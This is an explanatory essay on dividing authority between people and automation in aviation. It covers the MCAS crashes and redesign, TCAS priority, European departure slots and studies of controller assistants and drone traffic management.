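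Pilots could interrupt MCAS with the electric trim switches on the control wheel, which also move the stabiliser. But releasing the switches reset MCAS, which acted again five seconds later if the sensor still gave a high reading.

Suppose MCAS moves the stabiliser 2.5 degrees each time and the pilot corrects only 1.5 degrees before releasing the switch. Each cycle leaves the stabiliser 1 degree further out of position, so after four cycles it is 4 degrees out. The designers had limited the size of each activation but not the total. The pilot's correction also started the countdown to the next activation, so the pilot became part of the loop that was pushing the nose down.

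Pilots had three ways to resist, each with a weakness:

- **Trimming back** worked if they fully corrected every activation, but MCAS returned as long as the sensor reading stayed high.
- **Switching off the stabiliser motor** stopped MCAS for good. It also took away the electric trim, so pilots had to turn a wheel by hand. Concerns about the force this required during the accidents later led the FAA to order tests.
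- **Pulling the control column** raised the nose at first, but after several activations it was no longer enough.

For decades, pulling the column on earlier Boeing models also stopped a stabiliser that was moving by itself. Satcom Guru's *Flawed Assumptions Pave Path to Disaster* (2019) quotes an international review that found this no longer worked when MCAS malfunctioned.

### Two accidents and the redesign

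On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the sea near Jakarta, killing 189 people. The aircraft had shown the same fault on its previous flight, when the crew switched off the stabiliser motor and landed safely. The FAA initially concluded from this that an average crew could work out the problem and handle it with existing procedures.

Indonesia's investigators found that MCAS took its data from a single sensor, which was faulty, and that the pilots had not been told about the system, according to a summary of KNKT's *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019). Euronews (2019) reported that they also blamed inadequate training and poor maintenance. The crew had switches that would have stopped MCAS, but had to work out that they needed them without knowing that MCAS existed.

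The FAA at first required a revised emergency procedure but no change to the software. Four months later, on 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed shortly after take-off, killing 157 people.

Investigators disagreed about the cause of the second accident. Ethiopia's final report attributed it to repeated nose-down commands from MCAS after a false sensor reading, as quoted in AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) wanted the probable cause to include the crew's inadequate use of electric trim and engine thrust, according to AVweb's *NTSB Challenges Ethiopian Aviation Authority On Max Crash Final Report* (2022). The NTSB also pointed out that Boeing had given airlines information about MCAS before the accident.

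Both accounts are reasons not to rely on a right to cancel. If the crew could have saved the aircraft by using the trim better, a published procedure and working switches were not enough to ensure that they did. The FAA later adopted this view and required that safe flight after such a failure not depend on how quickly the crew carried out a procedure. In November 2020, the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020) replaced the 2018 emergency directive.

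The redesign changed every part of the function except the basic threshold:

| | Original MCAS | Redesigned MCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | One | Two, with no activation if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees |
| Repetition | Could act again each time the pilot used the trim switches | Acts once, until the angle of attack has fallen again |
| Total movement | No limit across repeated activations | No more than 2.5 degrees each time the angle of attack is high |
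| Trim switches | Interrupt MCAS, then reset it | Pause MCAS, which can then only complete its single command |
| Control column | Could become too weak to raise the nose | Always keeps enough effect to control the aircraft |

When the sensors disagree, the software now leaves the decision to the pilots. Without MCAS, the column would feel too light in the rare manoeuvres that Boeing designed MCAS for, but that is much less dangerous than a nose that keeps dropping.

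### Decisions that leave people too little time

The engineer Toshiyuki Inagaki has argued that machines should have priority in some decisions because people have too little time to make them. One such decision is whether to reject a take-off. At 140 knots, an airliner covers about 72 metres of runway a second, and above a certain speed it can no longer stop before the runway ends. If an engine fails just below that speed, a pilot who takes three seconds to decide uses more than 200 metres of runway. Inagaki's argument gives machines priority only at particular moments.

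The pilots at Überlingen had more time, 36 seconds from the first resolution advisory to the collision, but they could not use it to reach a better decision. The aircraft were closing at more than 360 metres a second in the dark, and the BFU found that neither crew could judge the other's path by eye until it was too late to avoid a collision.

An industry safety notice reported by FlightGlobal advises pilots to follow a TCAS advisory even when they can see another aircraft, because they may be looking at the wrong one. It also warns that TCAS data is more up to date than the controller's radar, especially when an aircraft is climbing or descending fast.

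Coordination is a further reason to give TCAS priority over the pilot. Once the systems on two aircraft have issued coordinated commands, each crew's safety depends on what the other crew does. A pilot who improvises, even skilfully, can make the other crew's correct response dangerous. This argument applies only to functions that coordinate with others, so it does not support giving priority to MCAS, which acted on one aircraft alone.

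### What sensors and thresholds leave out

A protective function can respond only to what its designers chose to measure. TCAS cannot detect an aircraft without a working transponder, and if the transponder does not report altitude, TCAS cannot determine whether the pilots should climb or descend. It also does not issue resolution advisories very close to the ground, where a command to descend could cause a crash.

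The original MCAS did not compare its sensor reading with that of the aircraft's second sensor, which could have revealed the fault. Pilots could check other instruments and feel how the aircraft was moving, so in principle they were better placed than the software to recognise that the nose was not too high. But the same false reading set off several other warnings, which made the situation harder to understand.

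Giving the person priority therefore helps only if the person can tell a false activation from a genuine one. Suppose a function activates 1,000 times, and people who can cancel it do so for 5 per cent of the genuine activations but fail to do so for 20 per cent of the false ones.

| False activations | Bad outcomes if nobody can cancel | Bad outcomes if people can cancel |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 49 + 4 = 53 |
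| 200 | 200 | 40 + 40 = 80 |

With these error rates, machine priority is better as long as fewer than about 6 per cent of activations are false. This threshold rises if people have less time and make more mistakes, and falls if a false activation does more harm than a missed one. A needless TCAS climb usually changes the aircraft's altitude by a few hundred feet and causes some discomfort, while a needless nose-down command near the ground can destroy the aircraft.

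Even with a reliable sensor, a large share of a function's activations can be false if the danger it guards against is rare. The FAA describes the manoeuvres that call for MCAS as outside normal operation. If pilots flew one of them on one flight in 100,000, and the sensor failed as often, half of all activations would be false. Functions that guard against very rare dangers therefore need especially good sensor checks, or must be easy for people to cancel.

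### When each should have priority

Machine priority is easiest to justify when a person has too little time to decide, the machine has better information than the person, and its action is small and ends by itself. TCAS largely meets these conditions, but the original MCAS did not, because its action could build up over several minutes and its information was worse than the pilots'. Boeing now promises that pilots can always override MCAS with the control column, which lets them resist it without first diagnosing the fault.

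The case for giving people priority over an automated function is stronger when they can see that a sensor is wrong, or when the right action depends on goals that the function does not measure. But the authority to override may be of little use in an emergency unless people know that the function exists and can stop it without losing other controls.

Whether the person is ready to take control also matters. Under SAE International's scale of driving automation, a Level 3 system hands back control as soon as the driver asks for it, while a Level 4 or 5 system may delay. A short delay could protect someone who wakes up in fast traffic and grabs the wheel, but it could be dangerous if the person has noticed a hazard the sensors missed, such as a flooded road.

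## How goals, plans and rules set above restrict action below

A TCAS command lasts for seconds, but a goal or rule from a higher level can restrict people and machines for hours or years. The restriction usually builds up in steps, as a frame suggests certain goals, the goals favour certain plans, and each plan rules out some actions for whoever carries it out.

Suppose a crowd gathers in a city square beneath a drone route. If the controller sees this as a traffic problem, they will try to keep the drones apart, perhaps by sending them over the square at different altitudes. A controller who sees a danger to people on the ground will instead geofence the square, which closes the route to a drone even when no others are flying there.

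The first controller is free to close the square but may never think of it. The drones can't use their routes because a rule forbids it. A human pilot could break that rule in an emergency and justify it afterwards, but software that treats the geofence as a fixed limit will never plan a route through it.

### Limits on what a machine may choose

*Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020) formally defines this kind of restriction for robots that can work with different amounts of human involvement. Its "levels of autonomy" describe how much a robot may do without a person, so they are separate from the six control levels.

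| Level of autonomy | What the machine needs from a person |
|---|---|
| 0. None | The person performs the action |
| 1. Verified | The person approves the action beforehand |
| 2. Supervised | The person watches and can step in |
| 3. Unsupervised | Nothing |

A policy gives an action for each state the machine might be in, and the level of autonomy at which to perform it. The "autonomy profile", κ, lists the levels the machine may use for each action in each state. This profile narrows the set of all policies, Π, to Π<sub>κ</sub>, the set of policies that never use a forbidden level. The machine chooses the policy in Π<sub>κ</sub> with the lowest expected cost, including the cost of human help.

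Suppose a delivery robot has to pass three doors and can use any of the four levels at each. It has 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible policies. If the profile allows only levels 0 and 1, the robot has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. If the profile fixes the level at every door, only one policy remains.

A limit can never reduce the penalty the robot estimates, because the best of 8 policies cannot beat the best of all 64, but it can reduce the actual penalty if the estimate is wrong. Suppose asking for approval adds 4 penalty points per door, and the robot expects opening a door by itself to add 1. If one attempt in ten also causes damage worth 50 points, the true average is 1 + 5 = 6. A rule that makes the robot ask therefore reduces the average penalty by 2 points per door, although the robot estimates that the rule adds 3.

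Basich and colleagues recommend tight limits on a robot's autonomy where failure would have serious consequences and looser ones where the consequences would be minor. If the initial limits are too tight, the robot may never reach the best policy. Without limits, it may do something dangerous while still learning. Their robots can widen their own limits with experience, but must get a person's permission before trying a forbidden level of autonomy.

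In a simulated delivery task, the robot asked for approval for 45.8 per cent of its actions on the first run. By the 150th run, it no longer asked for approval, performed 87.5 per cent of its actions unsupervised and left the rest to a person.

The right limit on autonomy can also change during an action. In another experiment, a self-driving car had to use the oncoming lane to pass an obstacle. It could safely stop and wait for approval before pulling out, but not once it was in the oncoming lane. At that point, the profile no longer required approval and instead had a supervisor ready to take over.

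### How Brussels sets a departure time

European flow management, which the controllers call "the Computer in Brussels", restricts people in a similar way. The Network Manager, a unit of EUROCONTROL, runs it and keeps some aircraft on the ground when too many are about to enter a sector, a block of airspace with its own controllers. The Network Manager's area had 11.1 million flights in 2025, according to EUROCONTROL's *European Aviation Overview 2025* (2026).

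Pierre (2025), in *ATFCM Operations Manual*, sets out the procedure for the staff who operate the system:

1. After consulting the local flow managers, the Network Manager sets a limit for the sector, with a start time, an end time and a number of flights per hour.
2. Software called Computer Assisted Slot Allocation (CASA) creates an empty list of slots. A limit of 28 flights an hour for four hours produces 112 slots, about two minutes apart.
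3. Airlines file their flight plans, which also count as requests for slots. CASA gives each flight a provisional slot, mainly according to when it would reach the sector.
4. CASA rearranges the list as new plans and cancellations arrive.
5. Two hours before a flight is due to leave its gate, CASA issues the slot and sends the calculated take-off time to the airline and the control tower.
6. CASA then checks every minute whether it can give the flight a better time.

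Suppose a flight is due to leave its gate at 10:00, take off at 10:15 and enter the sector at 11:00. The first free slot is at 11:24, so CASA delays take-off by 24 minutes, to 10:39, and sends the message at 8:00. The aircraft may take off between 10:34 and 10:49, from five minutes before the calculated time to ten minutes after it. If a second limit, at the destination airport, would delay the flight by 35 minutes, the longer delay applies to both limits and the take-off time becomes 10:50.

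The decisions in this example belong to different control levels:

| Control level | Decision | Who or what makes it |
|---|---|---|
| 6. Frames | The sector faces more traffic than its controllers can handle | Local flow managers and the Network Manager |
| 5. Effects | Prevent overload and use the available capacity | European law |
| 4. Values | Accept 28 flights an hour and delay the rest | The Network Manager, after consulting local flow managers |
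| 3. Generic | Serve flights in the order in which they planned to enter | European law and CASA's designers |
| 2. Implementation | This flight takes off at 10:39 | CASA |
| 1. Physical | The aircraft waits at its gate | The tower controller and the pilot |

Managers limit how many flights can enter a sector each hour, and software then uses that limit to set take-off times for other people. A small change in the limit can make a large difference to the delays below. Suppose 34 flights an hour are due to enter the sector, evenly spaced, and the limit is 28. After three hours, 102 flights have been due but only 84 slots have passed, so a flight due at that moment waits about 39 minutes. If the managers set the limit at 30 instead, the same flight waits 24 minutes.

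### What a slot takes away

The tower controller at the departure airport can no longer decide freely when an aircraft leaves. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) No 255/2010* (2010) requires the tower to include the departure slot in the flight's clearance and ensure that the flight keeps to it. If the Network Manager suspends a flight plan, the tower must refuse take-off. The controller may therefore have to hold an aircraft that is ready to go, even when the runway is empty.

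Within the 15-minute window, the controller can still choose the order of departures and their exact times. LVNL (2024), the Dutch air traffic control organisation, explains that the window is mainly there to help controllers deal with congestion at the airport.

A tower can also ask for more time, but at many airports the extension is at most ten minutes. According to Pierre, staff in Brussels check whether the later time would overload any of the restricted areas on the route, and refuse if it would. *ATFM Policy Review*, a 2026 paper from IFATCA, the international federation of controllers' associations, says that controllers are responsible for implementing measures that originate in the flow management unit. Tower controllers are therefore responsible for a take-off time that they did not choose and cannot change on their own.

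Pilots still fly the aircraft, but a captain cannot leave early just because the flight is ready, and a flight that is ready late may miss its departure window and face a longer delay.

Airlines lose control over part of their timetable. They must file a single plan for each flight, so they cannot hold several places in the queue. They can still file a later departure or a route that avoids the congested sector. By default, CASA assigns a better time as soon as it finds one, but an airline can choose to receive proposals instead and refuse those that don't suit it.

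During strikes and some other disruptions, managers can set a threshold for long delays. If a flight's delay exceeds it, the airline has 20 minutes to confirm the provisional time or lose the slot to someone else.

Some flights are exempt, including search and rescue, firefighting and life-critical medical evacuation flights, and those carrying heads of state. States can exempt others, but a state that exempts more than 0.6 per cent of its annual departures must explain why to the European Commission.

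Nothing physically stops an aircraft from leaving outside its window, so the rule's effect depends on compliance. *EUROCONTROL Data Snapshot #47 on ATFM slot tolerance windows*, published by ATC Network, reports that the share of flights with slots that left outside their window in summer fell from 21.3 to 5.6 per cent over 20 years. Among Europe's 30 busiest airports in summer 2024, the share ranged from 0.3 per cent at Oslo to 21 per cent at Istanbul Sabiha Gökçen. A high share may mean that an airport is too crowded to get every aircraft to the runway in time, rather than that controllers ignore the rule.

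Counting the options that remain would show how much freedom these rules remove better than measuring delay does. Flow management delays averaged 2.4 minutes per flight in 2025, according to EUROCONTROL, but a flight can receive a slot with no delay and still have to take off within the window.

### Counting the remaining options

Researchers at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands developed a way to measure how much room an aircraft in flight has to maneuver. They take every combination of heading and speed the aircraft could fly and remove those that would bring it into conflict with other traffic. The remaining combinations are its "solution space", and the measure is their share of the total.

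The same count can include rules. Suppose a drone can choose among 24 headings, 15 degrees apart, and five speeds, which makes 120 combinations.

| Limit | Combinations it removes | Combinations left | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 120 | 100% |
| Other traffic | 50 | 70 | 58% |
| A geofence | 40 | 30 | 25% |
| A required arrival time | 24 | 6 | 5% |

The surrounding traffic leaves 70 combinations open. The two decisions from above, the geofence and the arrival time, remove 64 of those 70.

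Each row counts only combinations that the earlier rows left open, so the table does not show how much freedom the drone would regain if a given rule were dropped. Dropping the arrival time would restore all 24 combinations, for a total of 30. Dropping the geofence might restore far fewer than 40, because many of those combinations could also miss the arrival time. If 32 of them do, dropping the geofence restores only 8, for a total of 14. In that case, a controller who wants to give the drone more freedom should relax the arrival time, even though the table lists a larger number for the geofence.

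The count also treats all options as equal. Six combinations in different directions are more useful than six neighbouring ones, which a single helicopter might block all at once. The count does not show who chooses, either. If the drone's software picks one of the six and the controller cannot influence the choice, only the software has that freedom.

Counting options works best at the bottom two control levels, where someone can list them all. Nobody can list every goal a controller might adopt or every way of interpreting a situation, so the measure cannot be used to compare freedom at level 1 with freedom at level 6.

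### Tower controllers and drone software

*Human Interactions with Uncrewed Air Traffic Management*, a Delft thesis (Janisch, 2026), studies a system in which a person sets limits and software decides what to do within them. Janisch designed a display for tower controllers at airports with drones nearby. The controllers managed conventional aircraft and could close airspace to drones, while an automated traffic system managed the drones. Controllers tried the design in three simulations, and Janisch revised it after each one.

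In the first simulation, the controllers had geofences and could see the drones' planned actions. Geofences alone were too imprecise because they ruled out some routes without specifying which of the remaining routes the controller would prefer. The drones could comply with a geofence and still go somewhere the controller did not expect.

The second version let controllers command individual drones to take another route, circle or land. Controllers most often used an active strategy, steering drones around aircraft one at a time, much as they would direct conventional traffic. Some instead used a passive strategy, closing larger areas, which kept the traffic apart but made the drones' routes less efficient. Controllers preferred the passive strategy when busy, which is consistent with the argument about limited attention.

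For the third simulation, Janisch added a tool that highlighted conflicts and let controllers close several areas at once. The tool helped controllers notice conflicts, but they could not always resolve them. Several times, aircraft and drones came closer together than the rules allow. Controllers who used the active strategy had the most trouble. The passive strategy seemed safest overall, while individual commands worked best as a last resort.

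The controllers chose their own strategies, so the results do not prove that the passive strategy caused the better safety record. Those who steered drones individually may have faced harder situations or noticed problems later. The display also changed between simulations, which makes it hard to separate the tools' effects.

The controllers had authority over the drones' airspace and a direct way to use it, but Janisch concludes that a better display was not enough, because the drone system's decisions were too hard to predict and closing airspace at short notice was a poor way to resolve an imminent conflict. Janisch suggests more permanent separation on the standard routes of conventional aircraft, rules for how drones should fly around those aircraft, and possibly a second person to manage the airspace closures. The first two changes would give the drones less freedom but let the controllers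 plan with more confidence.

### How rules can create freedom

A rule set at a higher level restricts the people or machines below it, but it can also make their behaviour predictable, which lets others make plans that depend on that behaviour. Janisch's proposal for drone flight rules is an example.

Departure slots free up time for controllers in busy sectors by limiting how many flights reach them each hour. Suppose each flight takes 100 seconds of a controller's attention. With 34 flights an hour, the controller has 200 seconds an hour left for other work. With 28, the controller has 800. The extra time lets the controller plan, but the slots take some freedom from a tower controller hundreds of kilometres away, who has to hold an aircraft at its gate.

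A common rule also saves people from negotiating. If airlines had to agree on the order of each pair of flights separately, 34 flights would require 561 agreements. With one list in order of planned entry, each airline needs only its own take-off times. Airlines would probably find a quicker method than bargaining over pairs, but that method would also be a rule they had to agree on.

The predictability of traffic depends on flights leaving within their departure windows. When about one in five leaves outside its window, as in the early 2000s, the sector's controllers have to allow for surprises. Compliance has since improved, which ATC Network attributes partly to better coordination at airports and local awareness campaigns. Departures are now more predictable, but the figures don't measure whether controllers have used this to plan better.

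The people who gain freedom are also often different from those who lose it. An airline whose flight waits 39 minutes gains little from the calmer sector ahead, apart from a safer flight. If the sector could safely have handled 32 flights an hour, part of that wait was unnecessary. EUROCONTROL attributed 58 per cent of en route flow management delay in 2025 to a lack of capacity and staff. A fair queue makes such a shortage easier to accept, but only more capacity or fewer flights would end it.

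### Authority that exists only on paper

A person can quickly change how they see a situation, but the automation below may lack the abilities that the new view requires. Basich and colleagues describe, for example, a robot that can push doors open but cannot pull them. Its supervisor approves every attempt on a push door and refuses all others. If the robot cannot tell the two kinds of door apart, the supervisor's consistent answers look random to it.

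The supervisor has the authority to set the rule "open only the doors you can push", but the robot cannot follow it. The supervisor can instead forbid the robot to open any doors, which leaves some of its ability unused, or decide at each door, which puts the supervisor back in detailed control.

If drone software accepts geofences, a controller can keep drones out of any area the controller marks. But if the controller decides that drones should avoid crowds wherever they form, the software must also be able to detect crowds. Otherwise the controller has to watch the streets and move the geofences by hand, because the software can apply a geofence but cannot determine when and where one is needed.

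Flow management can exempt medical evacuations automatically because their flight plans carry a code that the software recognises. Suppose that, during a long disruption, managers wanted to give priority to flights whose passengers would otherwise be stranded overnight. European law would allow this change in the order of flights if the parties formally agreed on it and it benefited the network. But CASA would also need data on which passengers had no later flight, and flight plans do not contain it.

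Staff could still move a few flights forward by hand, but managers could not apply their new priority to the whole network on a busy day. The network handled 37,034 flights on the busiest day of 2025. If 2 per cent of them qualified and each took two minutes to check and move, the work would take about 25 hours.

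## Designing shared authority across levels

Designers can examine each decision in a system to find gaps between authority and ability, such as flow management's missing data on stranded passengers. They need to work out what the person has to see, what that person may decide, how the decision takes effect and how much time there is to make it. The National Academies list similar choices for teams of people and AI, including how much control the AI has over a task, when it has that control and in how much detail people can direct it.

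A person may see, decide and act at different levels of control, and the further apart these levels are, the more the person has to translate between them.

### Information at the wrong level

In the drone traffic episode, the map showed only crosses, and the operator had to infer from them whether there were too many conflicts. A designer could replace the crosses with a single light that turns red when conflicts exceed a limit. The light would give the operator information at the level of the decision, but would not show what that information was based on. It might stay green because the software gives a conflict between two delivery drones the same weight as one between an air taxi and an ambulance helicopter. An operator who sees only the conclusion can do little except accept or reject it, which is the kind of passive supervision that Holmberg and colleagues warn about.

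Software can also influence a decision by selecting the options. If it can leave some out, and the person has no other way to learn about them, it may hold more power than the person who chooses. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011) point out in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* that collecting options nevertheless looks like a humbler job than choosing one. For example, if software finds five routes and shows a controller only two, the controller who picks one has decided less than it appears.

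Johnson and colleagues recommend identifying what the person and the computer need from each other at every step. A person approving an action needs to know what it is, the reasoning behind it and how confident the computer is. The computer needs the person's approval and any constraints on the action. An interface with only a description and an "approve" button leaves out the reasoning and the confidence, and gives the person no way to add a constraint.

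### Consulting people at their own level

The engineer Amy Pritchett argued that people are fundamentally bad at monitoring automation for rare failures, according to Aerospace America's *Professor Amy Pritchett Calls for Team Autonomy to Safeguard Global Airspace* (2026). She called for teams in which people and automation depend on each other and share responsibility.

The Reduced Autonomy Workspace, which Nylin and colleagues first called the Autonomy Degradation Workspace, is a design for such a team. When the conflict-resolution automation reaches the limit of its authority, it consults the controller, who is working on goals and longer-term plans.

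In the researchers' example, two aircraft are about to pass closer than the required 5 nautical miles. The most efficient solution is to turn one of them slightly right, but this would take it 1.7 miles closer to the neighbouring sector than the rules allow. A left turn follows the rules but makes the flight longer. The automation needs help because it cannot arrange an exception with the neighbouring sector's controller.

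In this design, the automation asks the controller whether the aircraft may fly closer to the border than the rule allows, for the sake of an efficient solution, and reports that it has found no conflicting traffic there. This presents the problem in terms of goals (level 5). The controller only has to decide whether the benefit justifies asking for an exception, a trade-off at level 4, and the automation then converts the answer into a right or left turn. If the automation asked whether to turn the aircraft left or right, a question about plans (level 3), the controller would have to find the two aircraft, work out why there was a choice and compare the results.

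The timing of the question depends on three limits:

- **The deadline** is when the automation needs an answer in order to turn the aircraft in time.
- **The minimum response time** is fixed, so that controllers know how long they will have.
- **The horizon** is the earliest point at which the automation may ask. Controllers can adjust it, because very early questions may concern problems that never develop.

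Suppose the deadline is 10:10, the minimum response time is two minutes and the horizon is eight minutes. The automation can ask the controller at any time between 10:02 and 10:08. It estimates how busy the controller is, for example from eye movements and use of the equipment, and picks a suitable moment. If it finds none, it turns the aircraft left without asking. It also turns the aircraft left if it asks and the controller doesn't answer.

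Nylin and colleagues let the timing of the questions vary but keep their level constant. They expect controllers to work at about the same level most of the time, and the automation cannot detect in real time when that changes. Constant wording also makes the questions more predictable.

The higher-level question still omits some of the reasoning behind it. In the example, the automation has already rejected changes of speed and altitude, but this isn't included in the question. The automation also decides whether to consult the controller at all, so a controller who was busy all afternoon might have no say in any of these trade-offs.

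That is a small loss when the result is a few extra miles. Nylin and colleagues limit the design to situations where a missed answer reduces efficiency but not safety, and leave critical situations to alarms and backup systems. They also suggest treating frequent missed answers as a sign that something is wrong.

The researchers worked through one scripted scenario, so they showed that the steps can fit together in time. They did not measure whether controllers would find the work easier.

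### The LACC-LOA matrix

To describe divisions of work like this one, Lundberg, Duchevet and Spyrou proposed in 2026 that evaluators use a matrix with the control level (LACC) on one side and the level of automation (LOA) on the other. The prototype for managing drone traffic would fill part of it roughly like this:

| Control level | The machine informs | The person delegates or collaborates | The machine works alone |
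|---|---|---|---|
| 4. Values | Software shows congestion, and the operator sets the limit | | |
| 3. Generic | | The operator draws a geofence, and software replans the routes | |
| 1. Physical | | | Drones steer and avoid each other |

Someone who described this prototype as "highly automated" would be right about the bottom row and wrong about the top one.

Lundberg and colleagues tested the matrix in online workshops by analysing a key scenario for each of six digital aviation assistants. Most of the assistants covered several levels of automation. The control levels added information about where the person and the AI each did their main mental work. In the researchers' terms, evaluators could ask "control over what?" as well as who had control.

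The matrix came from HAIKU, a European research project on AI assistants for aviation, according to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 1*. The six assistants in the test were probably the project's own. Two were for pilots, one to help after a startling event and one to help replan a route. The other four were for tower controllers, urban air traffic coordinators, airport safety staff and people monitoring the spread of infection in airports. Linköping University's *HAIKU* adds that the infection-monitoring assistant would also direct passengers to safe paths through the building.

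Two assistants can do the same share of their tasks but work at different levels of control. One that helps a startled pilot work out what has just happened works on frames (level 6), while one that guides a passenger along a corridor works mostly on implementation (level 2).

Adding control levels also makes it clearer which task a level of automation refers to. Johnson and colleagues observe that almost any machine counts as fully autonomous if someone defines its task narrowly enough. They give the example of vehicles in a driving competition that could follow a road but not deal with traffic. Such a vehicle is fully autonomous if its task is to follow an empty road, but semi-autonomous if its task is to complete the course.

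However, the matrix describes how work is divided but doesn't show whether that division is good. It doesn't record how long a person has to respond or whose decision prevails. Two analysts may also put the same decision in different cells.

### What Swedish controllers would delegate

In their 2025 study of a digital assistant for en-route control, Lundberg and colleagues tested these choices in a workshop with five participants. Two had worked as controllers, one for 25 years and the other for 35. A third had trained as a controller but had never worked as one. The fourth took part online and contributed less, and the fifth joined for the design session.

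Two controllers tried out two prototypes in a simulator. Both prototypes used dialogue windows with a timer, and the assistant took a default action if the controller did not respond.

The first prototype used a variant of the Reduced Autonomy Workspace to coordinate traffic at a sector border. An assistant in the neighbouring sector contacted the controller about a route that would pass close by. The participants considered this workable, although they thought the prototype showed too much detail about traffic that was not theirs.

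The second prototype was for resolving conflicts. One aircraft was flying from west to east across the paths of three others, and the assistant asked to take charge of it. The participants had several objections:

- The four flights affected one another. Any of the other aircraft could request a new route at any time, which would upset the assistant's plan, and the participants did not know how it would react.
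- The assistant displayed details of the conflict, which a controller working in that sector would already know. It did not show which factors it would take into account or how flexibly it would respond to changes.
- Controllers might lose skill if the assistant handled most conflicts and returned only the difficult ones.

Lundberg and colleagues concluded that designers need to identify which parts of the traffic form an independent process. The assistant could not manage one of the four flights separately because its safe path depended on the other three.

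Nylin and colleagues compare people and automation to musicians in an ensemble, who do not need to know every detail of each other's parts. This part of their design also conflicts with the participants' wish to know how the assistant would behave. Partial knowledge may be enough when the automation asks a single question about a border. In the conflict prototype, however, the controller would still have been directing the other three aircraft around the assistant's flight, and would have needed to be able to predict that flight.

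The participants then designed the third assistant, which looks for shorter routes, and the researchers built a working prototype of it during the workshop. Their scenario was a flight from Norway to Poland that could not take the direct route immediately because of restricted areas. A shorter route reduces such a flight's climate impact, but controllers may have to wait up to 30 minutes before they can turn the flight onto it.

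Soon after take-off, the controller would tell the assistant to look for a direct route. The assistant would repeatedly check for restricted areas and notify the controller when the route was clear. It would also open the existing conflict-detection tool, and the controller would check the route in about 10 seconds. The controller would have two brief exchanges with the assistant instead of watching the flight for a long time.

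This task was easier than conflict resolution to separate from the rest of the traffic. If the assistant failed to report a clear route, the flight would stay on its longer route, and nobody would have to rebuild a traffic plan at short notice.

The participants had designed the third assistant themselves, which may have made them kinder to it than to the other two.

### Delegation that changes with the workload

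The three Swedish prototypes each had a fixed job. An assistant can also take on more work as the controller gets busier. Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control*, describe a design of this kind from CODA, a European project whose name stands for "COntroller adaptive Digital Assistant". It has three modes:

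| Mode | What the assistant does | What the controller does |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Monitors and informs | Keeps all the tasks |
| Proactive-Light | Recommends taking over a routine task | Approves or rejects the recommendation |
| Proactive-Strong | Starts to take over a routine task and notifies the controller | Can veto the change |

The assistant selects a mode from estimates of the traffic, the number of routine tasks and the controller's mental state. It rates each as low (1), medium (2) or high (3), both now and in the near future, then combines the two ratings:

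**score = weight for now × current rating + weight for later × predicted rating**

The two weights add up to 1, and the highest of the three scores determines the mode. Suppose both weights are 0.5, traffic is medium (2) now and about to become high (3), and the other two scores are lower. The traffic score is then 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.5. If the threshold for Proactive-Light is 2, the assistant starts recommending tasks it could take over. It can move to Proactive-Strong only if the score passes a higher threshold and the estimate of the controller's mental state is reliable enough.

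To keep the mode from switching back and forth, the thresholds for reducing automation are lower than those for increasing it. The score must also stay past a threshold for a minimum time.

CODA's assistant may never take over conflict detection, conflict resolution or emergencies. It may help with a direct route that shortens a flight if the route is free of conflicts. If the controller wants the same route to resolve or avoid a conflict, the task stays with the controller. The turn onto the route is a level 2 decision in both cases, but the goal it serves at level 5 determines who may make it. A rule that allowed the assistant to handle "direct routes" in general would also allow it to handle those meant to resolve or avoid conflicts.

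The assistant may also lack information about the controller's plan. A controller sometimes delays an instruction deliberately, for example to keep options open for the order of arriving aircraft. The delay could look like an overdue task in the assistant's data. Controllers can therefore reject, veto or take back tasks that the rules would otherwise allow the assistant to handle.

Veyrié and colleagues developed the design in three workshops with eight experienced controllers, three student controllers and two engineering students. The two controllers in the last workshop objected to having only five seconds to veto, with one comment that "10 is better, 15 even better". They also wanted the option to reclaim a task until the assistant had started on it.

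This matters most in Proactive-Strong, because the heavy traffic that can trigger it is also likely to make a controller miss a five-second notice. The controller keeps final authority but may not have time to use it. Nylin and colleagues' automation would ask fewer questions in heavy traffic and accept a less efficient route. Both approaches let the automation proceed without an answer, so their safety depends on what the automation does by default.

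The controllers also wanted to know about mode changes in advance. They asked to see about five or six minutes into the past and future, and one said that three minutes "becomes uncomfortable". Mode changes affect how controllers plan traffic, so last-minute notice is of little use.

They wanted far less information about their own mental state, just a simple fatigue warning with details available on request. But they wanted a symbol on the radar screen beside any value the assistant had changed. These preferences suggest a reasonable compromise between raw detail and bare summaries, in which the interface shows what affects the next decision, marks who produced it and keeps the rest available.

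The workshops helped the researchers decide what to build, but did not measure whether the design reduces workload or prevents mistakes. The later two workshops each included only two experienced controllers, so the preferred veto time is a starting point for testing.

### Different levels of automation within one decision

CODA changes the level of automation from one moment to the next. A designer can also use different levels for different stages of the same decision. *Designing by Degree* (van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues, 2026) studied this approach for people supervising a fleet of uncrewed boats on naval surveillance.

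The researchers used an eight-level scale of automation. At level 4, the system proposes tasks and the person chooses among them. At level 6, the person sets goals, and the system chooses and carries out the tasks, which the person can stop only after they have begun. Two naval experts tried an interface for each of these two levels in a scenario that became steadily more urgent. Neither level was clearly better throughout, so the researchers combined them.

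| Stage | What the system does | What the person does | Level of automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observe | Gathers, filters and ranks detections | Looks at detailed data when needed | 6 |
| Orient | Proposes what the detections mean and explains why | Checks this against unfiltered data | 6, with some information as at level 4 |
| Decide | Ranks possible actions and gives reasons | Chooses one or creates another | 4, with explanations as at level 6 |
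| Act | Carries out routine manoeuvres | Approves critical actions | 6 for routine actions, 4 for critical ones |

Two other experts evaluated the mixed version. The researchers report that the experts' preferences depended on the situation and the stage, and that the mixed pattern best reflected operational, regulatory and technological realities. The study had four experts, and different people evaluated the uniform and mixed versions, so the results are a reason to try mixed patterns but don't measure how much better they are.

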